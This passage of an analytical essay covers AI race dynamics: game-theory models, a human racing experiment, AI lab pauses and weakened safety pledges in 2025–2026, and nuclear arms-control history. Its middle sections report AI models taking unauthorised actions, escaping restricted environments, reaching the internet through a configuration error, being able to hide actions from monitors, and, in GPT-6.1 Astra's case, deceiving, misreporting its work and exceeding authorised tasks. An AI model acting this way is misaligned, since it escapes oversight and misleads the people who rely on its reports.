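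What the companies reveal will probably matter too. A monitor could confirm that each company is keeping to an agreed pace without publishing how close the runner-up is. That would give the companies the reassurance they need to keep to that pace, but less of the information that makes a developer with a narrow lead reckless in the 2013 model. Secrecy can also prevent rivals from building the trust they need to reach an agreement, as Armstrong and colleagues mentioned in a footnote.

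Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models have two firms. With more firms, each has to trust and monitor more rivals, and one firm that refuses to pace its development can make the arrangement fail for the rest. Their result for July's model, that firms which see each other perfectly will stop by a definite point, also holds for more than two firms. But it requires every serious developer to be perfectly visible to the others, which is hard to achieve and may take government enforcement.

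### How people play the race

People may not behave like the firms in these models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 online participants who played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and immediately earned more points. Players could see each other's progress and earlier choices. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

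The player who had gone further won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. Winners and tied players then risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players who finished behind won no prize but faced no risk of a setback.

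In a nine-round game, the expected length, two players who always chose safe would earn 59 points each. Two who always chose unsafe could expect about 61 points each at the lowest maximum risk, 27 at the middle level and 7 at the highest. But one unsafe round was enough to beat a rival who always chose safe, and at the middle level it carried only a 6.7% chance of a setback. Taking a small risk was therefore very tempting, even where always choosing unsafe would leave both players much worse off.

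Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected players to choose safe development more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found almost no difference. They also expected a player's general taste for risk, measured by a separate choice between gambles, to predict unsafe choices, but it did not. Players in a group added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, chose unsafe development significantly more often than the others, so people did respond to risk.

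The paper's title comes from exploratory results, meaning patterns the researchers had not planned to test. The clearest was that players tended to follow a rival's unsafe move. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. The pattern was weaker in the type of regression the researchers had preregistered, where it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

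Evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker still. After a round in which both players had chosen safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe, but this difference was barely significant in one full analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just made an unsafe choice against a careful rival, the estimated effect was reversed, with those ahead more likely to choose unsafe again.

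These findings fit an assurance game better than a simple prisoner's dilemma, since many players seem to have based their own caution on their rival's. They do not show that competition caused the unsafe choices, because every participant had a rival, which left no comparison group. The setback also harmed only the player who had taken the risk. In the race that pessimists fear, one company's disaster harms everyone, including careful rivals, and the experiment cannot show how people would respond to that.

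In August, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had language models play the same game (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). Over the first five rounds, seven models chose unsafe development between 17% and 83% of the time, compared with 56% for people. Telling the models to be cautious or bold changed their choices drastically. In a test of how well a different, small model understood the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory, and the results are a poor guide to how AI systems would behave if companies let them make real decisions about speed and safety.

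## Have cautious AI developers been outpaced?

No leading AI developer has clearly fallen behind because it was cautious, but none has stayed cautious for long. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training in 2026, and OpenAI also cancelled a release, yet both were still releasing leading models that November. The pauses were short and mostly followed incidents. By that November, both companies had also made their safety promises depend partly on what their rivals did.

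### From GPT-2 to the pause letter

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. It published only a small version at first, fearing that people would use the full model for spam and fake news, and then released larger versions in stages. In August two recent graduates published their own full-size replica, so the delay kept the technology from others for only about six months. OpenAI released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It lost little by waiting, since hardly anyone was selling such models.

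By 2022, holding back could put an AI developer at a commercial disadvantage. Google kept its capable chatbot, LaMDA, from the general public, and Anthropic had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, by that summer but chose not to release it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November and won a market that either of them might have opened. Google announced its answer, Bard, in February 2023, a day before Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine, and Claude followed in March. This is the best historical case for the pessimists, because the company that moved first set the pace for two that had waited. Even so, both were among the leading developers in late 2026.

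In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technology, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 the week before. The letter called for a pause that included all key developers and that outsiders could verify, and it urged governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk signed it. No leading developer announced such a pause, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, in July. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he criticised the letter and did not commit to the six-month pause.

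The companies instead promised to manage the risks while they continued developing AI. In July 2023 several of them made voluntary commitments on safety and security. OpenAI reported that it had also founded an industry body with Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and was writing a policy for tracking dangerous abilities in its models.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if a model became too dangerous for its existing safeguards. Even delaying a launch was hard. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), retelling a Bloomberg account, describes how safety staff warned Amodei in February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. The model was about to launch, rivals were preparing their own launches, and Amodei was closing an investment round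 that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He ordered further tests, which took almost a week, and called the delay "painful". The tests showed that the model was less capable than the staff had feared.

Two months later, OpenAI revised its own policy. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set two thresholds: High capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical capability, which could open new ones. A model at either level needed safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk. However, TechRider's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice* noted that OpenAI could release a riskier model if a competitor had already released a similar one. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would tell the public that it was adjusting its requirements. Even with those conditions, a less careful company's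 release can lead a more careful company to lower its standards.

Competition also affected how quickly models came out. After Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman paused less important projects and moved staff to speed up GPT-5.2, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal ‘code red’*. He later said Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI "less than feared". This is good evidence that a rival's release can make a developer hurry, but Storyboard18 does not report that OpenAI skipped any safety test.

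The clearest evidence that rivalry weakens safety commitments came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the most advanced systems. It replaced the pledge with published plans for safety work and regular risk reports.

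This argument is reasonable if rivals would carry on, because a company that stops alone then gives up influence without making anyone much safer. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all do, nobody stops. Anthropic's new position resembles that of a player in an assurance game who doubts that the other side will be careful. In June the company proposed a solution, which did not convince critics. Scientific American reported that it wanted all leading laboratories, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began to build their own successors.

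### The pauses of August and September 2026

The pauses that followed were uncoordinated. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped, for two weeks, reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* attributes the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

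OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) observed that this went beyond repairing the systems involved in the attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* stated that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs and tests continued. According to its later post *Path to Astra*, that hold lasted until 28 August. OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra six days later, so the pause can't have delayed its next flagship for long.

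Anthropic disclosed its own pause at the end of August. It had stopped some training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in which its models took unauthorised actions. Nolan reports Anthropic's explanation that Claude Mythos 5 kept treating its environment as a simulation even after encountering evidence that it was connected to the live internet. The company built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test and alerts a person, and it cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. In April, well before the incidents became public, it had also begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work.

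More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow development, and some people in the industry credited it with the pauses. The letter may have helped, but both companies had also just learned that their own agents were attacking outsiders. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses and told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

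OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that this pause, which was broader than the first, applied to internal use of the most capable models as well as to reinforcement learning. OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of its restricted environments, and they found several, including previously unknown flaws in open-source software. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after making repairs, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

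That pause therefore produced real security improvements in 11 days, but outsiders could not confirm all of them. In an earlier pilot review, METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the groups had not verified the fixes.

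OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, such a lag makes a safe pace harder to sustain. To match the length of OpenAI's pause, a competitor would have had to rely on information twice as old as the pause was long.

### A cancelled release

On 28 September, while that pause was in force, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and that safety always involves a trade-off.

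This case is stronger evidence of restraint than the training pauses, because OpenAI acted on test results before the model could harm any customers. But a company that cared only about profit might also have held the model back, since customers don't want an assistant that lies about its work. A harder test of restraint would be a model that users liked but that endangered everyone else.

The decision still set OpenAI back. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same day, and OpenAI went into its annual developer conference without its planned flagship. But OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training, so not all the work was lost. By November it was selling GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts the new model 5.5 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on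 Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at 5% of the cost. OpenAI chose which results to present, so they don't establish that it led overall, but they make it hard to argue that cancelling the release left it far behind.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei announced the longest delay with a stated length on 30 November, when he published the second part of his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. Unlike the earlier pauses, this one did not follow an incident. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the decision proactive and said no credible concern about a security incident had prompted it.

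Anthropic delayed pretraining its next AI model so that it could protect its model weights better and improve alignment. The most detailed account, Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), reports that over the previous few months the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models), and was moving over 100 more. It had also begun to require that its most sensitive models be trained and run only on computers with tightly restricted access. Small-scale research and development continued, and Anthropic said it would extend the delay if its safety measures were not good enough by January.

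Amodei also announced a trial rule for any new model that advances the frontier. For 14 days after training, Anthropic will not use the model for research meant to make the next generation more capable, although it may use it for safety research once it has judged the model safe for internal use. This would give people time to study the model first. It is a small step, and the delay is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

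Nobody has published a figure for how much the delay harms Anthropic. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six months to a year. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes him on "costly delays" in launching models, both inside the company and to customers. It also reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models but had continued to update its top models in recent months. Neither Lotz nor the Associated Press mentions the pause in releases.

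Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, 11 days after it went public. The rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay, because Amodei's essay also described how Anthropic was using Claude to replace outside software with its own. Mynavi News reports that shares in several software companies fell as a result, and some buyers of Anthropic's shares may have been responding to the same news.

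The more demanding criticism is that a well-managed delay does not settle whether AI can be built safely. Amodei wrote that he believes it can, and that Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei believes this or why Anthropic would notice in time if he were wrong.

Amodei defends staying in the race by arguing that good practice spreads. He asks recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in it. OpenAI's promise in September to match Anthropic in admitting outside evaluators fits this account. But Mowshowitz says that neither company has given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. He also points out that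 Anthropic draws rivals into a race for superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that it could set the same example from second place.

### What rivals did, and what six weeks costs

Google kept releasing models throughout the autumn. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* places that model first on the Coding Agent Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and third on its broader Intelligence Index, with a score of 61. This is more modest than some reports, which had Neon taking the lead on a benchmark index in mid-November. An earlier Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, topped the Intelligence Index and several other rankings in late October, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*. Artificial Analysis had changed its method the day before, and the scores of Chinese open models fell sharply overnight, so a model's place on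 the index depends partly on how the index is built.

Neither model is evidence that Anthropic's delay harmed it. Carbon came out before Anthropic's postponed training was due to begin. Starting pretraining later can't affect customers until the finished model would have gone on sale, which here is probably some way into 2027.

Google's rise to first place could have more to do with OpenAI, which cancelled its October flagship, GPT-6.1 Astra, that same season. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how that model would have scored, and the lead already changed often. Epoch AI counted 17 changes between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median tenure of about seven weeks. If leads end at random with that median, a lead has about a 45% chance of ending in any six-week period, even when nobody pauses. A rival taking the lead during a pause is therefore weak evidence that the pause caused the change.

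Epoch AI's figures roughly suggest that, if every rival keeps its pace, a six-week delay sets a developer back by a little less than a typical stint in the lead. The delay would also use up about a third of the four months by which closed models led open ones this year. A developer can recover from either loss, and one that falls to second place can regain the lead with its next model. Anthropic may lose less than six weeks, since smaller experiments continue and its staff can use the time to improve the training data.

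However, a developer that delays by a week falls further behind as progress speeds up. At the faster pace that METR measured at Anthropic, six weeks brings about as much progress as 11 weeks did at the old pace. During an intelligence explosion, a six-week delay could decide who stays ahead, so developers would find it hardest to pause when a pause mattered most.

Most of what is known about the pauses, including their length, their scope and what work continued, comes from the companies themselves. Outsiders have investigated the incidents behind some of the pauses, but investigating an incident does not confirm that a company's computers stood idle. OpenAI and Anthropic also gain from a reputation for restraint, especially with regulators watching. Nolan describes them as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing down enough to lose customers.

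Looking only at today's leaders also introduces selection bias, because a developer careful enough to stop for years would no longer be among them. OpenAI and Anthropic have stayed near the frontier partly because they are cautious only within the limits that competition allows. In February, Anthropic put one such limit in writing when it made a pause conditional on a significant lead.

The events of 2026 refute the strongest version of the race claim, that rivalry makes any voluntary slowdown impossible. They are much weaker evidence that a developer could slow down for as long as pessimists think necessary. If making superintelligence safe took two extra years, a developer that waited alone would be waiting about 15 times as long as a leading developer typically stays ahead. If Amodei's estimate of the American lead is right, Chinese developers would overtake it well before the two years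 were up.

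## Does the record with nuclear weapons support optimism?

The record with nuclear weapons is the best-known case for optimism about a dangerous technology. No country has used one in war since 1945, and only nine countries have them, far fewer than President Kennedy feared in 1963. But luck seems to have played a part, and in February 2026 the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals expired.

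### A race against a rival that had dropped out

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms can split, and physicists who had fled the Nazis feared that Hitler would be the first to build an atomic bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how Britain began the first concerted bomb programme and the United States, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union soon followed. The American programme, the Manhattan Project, started in October 1941 and later took in the British scientists. The German programme "did not progress far". In 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of the research. The work continued on a small scale but never produced a working reactor.

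The Allies learned this only towards the end of the war. In November 1944 Alsos, an American mission hunting for German atomic secrets, found papers in Strasbourg that persuaded its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, that Germany had no bomb and could not build one soon. By then the Manhattan Project had spent about two years racing a bomb programme that Germany had in effect abandoned.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Manhattan Project's Los Alamos laboratory, wrote in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985) that he had wanted the Allies to have a bomb only to deter Hitler from using one. The book *Joseph Rotblat* quotes him as saying that he doubted early on whether this still justified his presence, but stayed because the Germans might find a shortcut. He resigned after learning in late 1944 that they had abandoned their project long before. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him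 the only scientist who left on moral grounds. According to Digital Commonwealth, US authorities nearly blocked his departure and told him not to discuss his reasons.

According to Rotblat, the colleagues who stayed most often cited scientific curiosity. Some expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He also recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Rotblat published that memory four decades later, so it is weak evidence of American policy. But the government clearly had uses for the bomb besides deterring Germany, since it tested one in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and dropped two on Japanese cities in August.

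The original fear that Hitler alone would have the bomb was reasonable, because even a small chance of this justified a large effort. But secrecy prolonged the fear after its cause had gone, and when the race ended, the Manhattan Project's leaders found other reasons to continue. AI developers may likewise keep going after their rivals slow down, since the people who join a project because of a rival may not be the ones who decide when to stop.

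### A calculation about the end of the world

The Manhattan Project also had to judge a risk to everyone on Earth. In July 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed Los Alamos, gathered a small group of theorists in Berkeley to work out how a bomb might behave. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the bomb's heat could fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. Fusion would release more heat, which might spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer took the question seriously enough to travel to Michigan to discuss it with Arthur Compton, who was in charge of the research.

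Such a fire could spread only if the burning air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost energy as radiation. Hans Bethe, another of the theorists, soon found that Teller's first estimate rested on unrealistic assumptions, and further work indicated that the losses would always exceed the gains. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller gave the best-known written version of the argument in a report dated August 1946, a year after the first test. They found a runaway reaction unlikely at any temperature, but recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

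It is unclear how large a risk the scientists would have accepted. In a 1959 magazine interview, the novelist Pearl Buck reported Compton as saying he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had been more than about three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive at the time, that threshold equals about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting the loss of all later generations. Bethe rejected the story and maintained that the calculations had ruled out the disaster and never given it a probability.

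This is good evidence that a developer in a race may still stop to check for catastrophe. But the check took little effort and the result was reassuring, so nobody learned whether the project would have stopped after a worrying one. The people who judged the risk also wanted to build the bomb. They worked in secret and gave nobody else a say, though the risk was to everyone on Earth.

The theorists were right about the atmosphere, but a later weapons calculation was badly wrong. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected an explosion of about six megatons and got about 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. An equally large error in the 1942 calculation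 could have killed everyone if it had understated the danger. Nobody has equations for the behaviour of a superintelligence like those the physicists had for the process they feared.

### The Baruch Plan

After Hiroshima, the United States offered to give up its monopoly on the bomb under certain conditions. A government committee, advised by a group under Oppenheimer, finished the first version of the offer in March 1946. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, starting with uranium mining, while countries could run safer activities such as medical research themselves. If a country seized a plant or secretly opened a mine, the others would have warning and time to react. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, this version relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

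The financier Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman appointed to present the offer to the United Nations, made it stricter by adding punishment for violators. He said no country should be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. On 14 June 1946 he told the new UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". Williams (2005) quotes these words and calls the plan revolutionary. Under the plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once the control system was working.

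The Soviet Union objected to this order of events. It would have had to open its territory to inspectors and halt its secret bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Even after disarming, the Americans would have known how to build them. The United States and its allies also had a majority in the UN, so without a veto the Soviet Union could expect to lose important votes. A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first ban and destroy nuclear weapons and then agree on controls. The Americans would then have had to trust Stalin, disarming before anybody could check whether he was building a bomb.

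Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. The two countries expected very different things from an agreement, their interests clashed around the world, and mistrust had been growing since early 1945. By mid-1946 the US administration had lost whatever hope it had for international control. The talks had failed by the end of that year, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

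The study is more encouraging about how far the idea got. Zaidi and Dafoe find that a radical proposal can become official policy when the danger is great enough, and can win over people who think mainly in terms of national power. However, that support may be "tenuous and cynical", and short-term aims, domestic politics and poor information shape much of what governments do. They also caution that this is a single case, that one large shock might have changed the outcome, and that historians know far more about the American side than the Soviet one. These cautions are somewhat at odds with their conclusion that failure was overdetermined. Still, the destruction of two cities was not enough to produce an agreement, even between countries that had just won a war together.

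### Fewer nuclear states than Kennedy feared

In March 1963 four countries had the bomb: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. Kennedy told reporters that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 unless efforts to stop the bomb's spread succeeded. More than 60 years later there are nine, as China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have joined the original four.

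The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, deserves part of the credit. It recognises five nuclear powers, which promise to pursue disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return may have peaceful nuclear technology. Nearly every country has joined. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) lists Israel, India and Pakistan among the exceptions, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

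Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency help to enforce the promise. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either takes large plants. Countries declare their nuclear material, and the inspectors measure it, seal containers and install cameras so that a theft or diversion would show up in the accounts. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq got round this system by running a secret programme alongside its declared facilities. The agency then obtained wider powers to look for undeclared activities, though only in countries that accept them. In 1992, inspectors found that North Korea's declarations did not match their measurements, but no one stopped the country from building a bomb, and it tested one in 2006.

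Several countries have shown that people can give up a powerful weapon, or a programme that could produce one, even while others keep theirs. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined the NPT in 1991. By 1996 Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had sent the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia. Sweden, South Korea, Taiwan, Brazil and Argentina all stopped work that could have led to a bomb. But later events have made such decisions less attractive. Ukraine gave up its warheads in return for assurances about its borders, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Libya ended its programme in 2003, and eight years later rebels overthrew its leader with help from NATO aircraft.

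The treaty was only one reason the bomb did not spread rapidly. Bombs are expensive and hard to make, and countries such as Germany and Japan could rely on American protection. Kennedy's figures were a warning about what would happen if governments did nothing, so they are not a fair test of his forecasting. Still, the strongest part of the optimist's case is that institutions helped to prevent the rapid spread he feared.

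### Warheads after New START

The world had more than 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s, according to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) put the total at 12,187 in January 2026, a fall of more than 80%. Its report, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), divides them as follows:

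| Warheads worldwide, January 2026 | Estimated number |
|---|---|
| Total, including retired warheads | 12,187 |
| Of these, in military stockpiles for potential use | 9,745 |
| Of these, deployed with missiles and aircraft | 4,012 |
| Of these, on high alert on ballistic missiles | 2,100 to 2,200 |

The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling old ones. SIPRI estimates that the total fell by 54 between January 2025 and January 2026, while the number available for use rose by roughly 130 (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*). SIPRI expects the total to start rising in the coming years. China now has about 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country, and in March France announced an increase in its arsenal.

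The treaties behind much of the decline have also ended. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, and that Russia suspended its participation in 2023. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, the two largest arsenals were without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century.

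Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump turned him down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and by December there were still no negotiations on a replacement. The Trump administration wants any new agreement to include China. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that China has consistently rejected three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

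Putin, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that their statement set out no steps towards limits. It also notes a possible opening, because Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China will negotiate. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* quotes Trump as saying "Once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard to not have them" after the meeting.

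The NPT is under strain too. Its review conference in May was the third in a row to end without an agreed text. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) blames a deadlock over Iran. Geo News reports that negotiators had by then dropped a direct call for the United States and Russia to begin talks on replacing New START. The treaty remains in force, but countries without nuclear weapons have less reason to keep their side of the bargain when countries with them are expanding their arsenals.

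Some older arrangements have survived. The European Council on Foreign Relations describes centres in the United States and Russia that work around the clock and warn each other of certain missile launches. On 11 September 2001 the Americans used this channel to assure the Kremlin that their raised alert was not aimed at Russia. Such measures make it less likely that one side will mistake the other's actions for an attack, though they do not reduce the number of weapons.

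### Three near misses

Deploying a weapon creates risks that its owners cannot fully control, even though a warhead has no aims of its own. On 24 January 1961, an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. One of them went through most of the steps needed to arm it. Parker Jones, who supervised weapon safety at the Sandia laboratory, concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. The designers had meant several safeguards to work together, but the others failed in the crash.

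The second case happened on 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis. American warships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow, its batteries were low and the heat was severe. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on B-59, recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on that submarine rather than one of the three others in its group, helped to calm him, and B-59 surfaced.

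Historians do not agree on how close this came to a nuclear attack. Orlov's account became widely known only in 2002, and the commander of another submarine in the group doubted that Savitsky had given such an order. Arkhipov placed the most dangerous moment after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it and fired warning shots that the captain could have taken for an attack. In both versions, exhausted men with a nuclear weapon could not reach their superiors and might have misread what the Americans were doing. Nobody can know whether Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would have managed to prevent a wider war if the crew had fired the torpedo.

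On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would begin with far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had in fact mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

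Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who became an expert on nuclear command, considered the Petrov incident the closest the world had come to accidental nuclear war. The Soviet military had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, is more sceptical. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and Podvig argues that the commanders above him would have waited for other evidence before retaliating. If Podvig is right, the system was safer than the popular story suggests, but it still depended on commanders judging soundly within minutes and on the radar not being wrong at the same time.

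Governments did learn from the dangers they recognised. The Cuban crisis led Washington and Moscow to set up a direct communications link in 1963, and the United States fitted many of its weapons with electronic locks that open only with a code. But people can't learn from a near miss they don't hear about. The Americans didn't know for decades that B-59 had carried a nuclear torpedo, and Soviet authorities kept Petrov's false alarm secret until after the Cold War. Optimists about AI also rely on trial and error, which works much less well when near misses are kept secret.

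### Institutions, deterrence and luck

Scholars explain the absence of nuclear war in different ways. Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist, gave most of the credit to deterrence. He argued that leaders become very cautious when they know an attack would destroy their own country, so even a wider spread of the bomb might make war less likely. Scott Sagan replied that military organisations have accidents, hide their mistakes and follow routines that can defeat a leader's caution. John Mueller thinks the major powers had little wish for another world war, with or without the bomb. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, came to believe that luck had prevented a nuclear war.

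These explanations can all be partly true. Deterrence fits the behaviour of Kennedy and Khrushchev, who both drew back once they saw where the crisis was heading. It fits the submarine incident less well, because neither leader knew what was happening there. SIPRI reports that in May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, and that both countries then took steps to avoid escalation. Fear of nuclear war may have limited that conflict, but it did not prevent the attacks. We can't tell from the outcome alone how much each explanation contributed, because people who had survived by luck would see the same peaceful record as people who had never been in much danger.

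Rival states have had nuclear weapons for more than 75 years without destroying each other, and have at times agreed to cut their arsenals. This refutes the view that rivals with a catastrophic technology must soon destroy each other. But it does not show that the good outcome was reliable, because a different officer on B-59, or one more failed safeguard at Goldsboro, might have led to disaster. The institutions that did most to improve the odds also came late. The NPT took effect 25 years after Hiroshima, and the number of warheads kept rising for well over a decade after that.

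## When have societies held back or contained other dangerous technologies?

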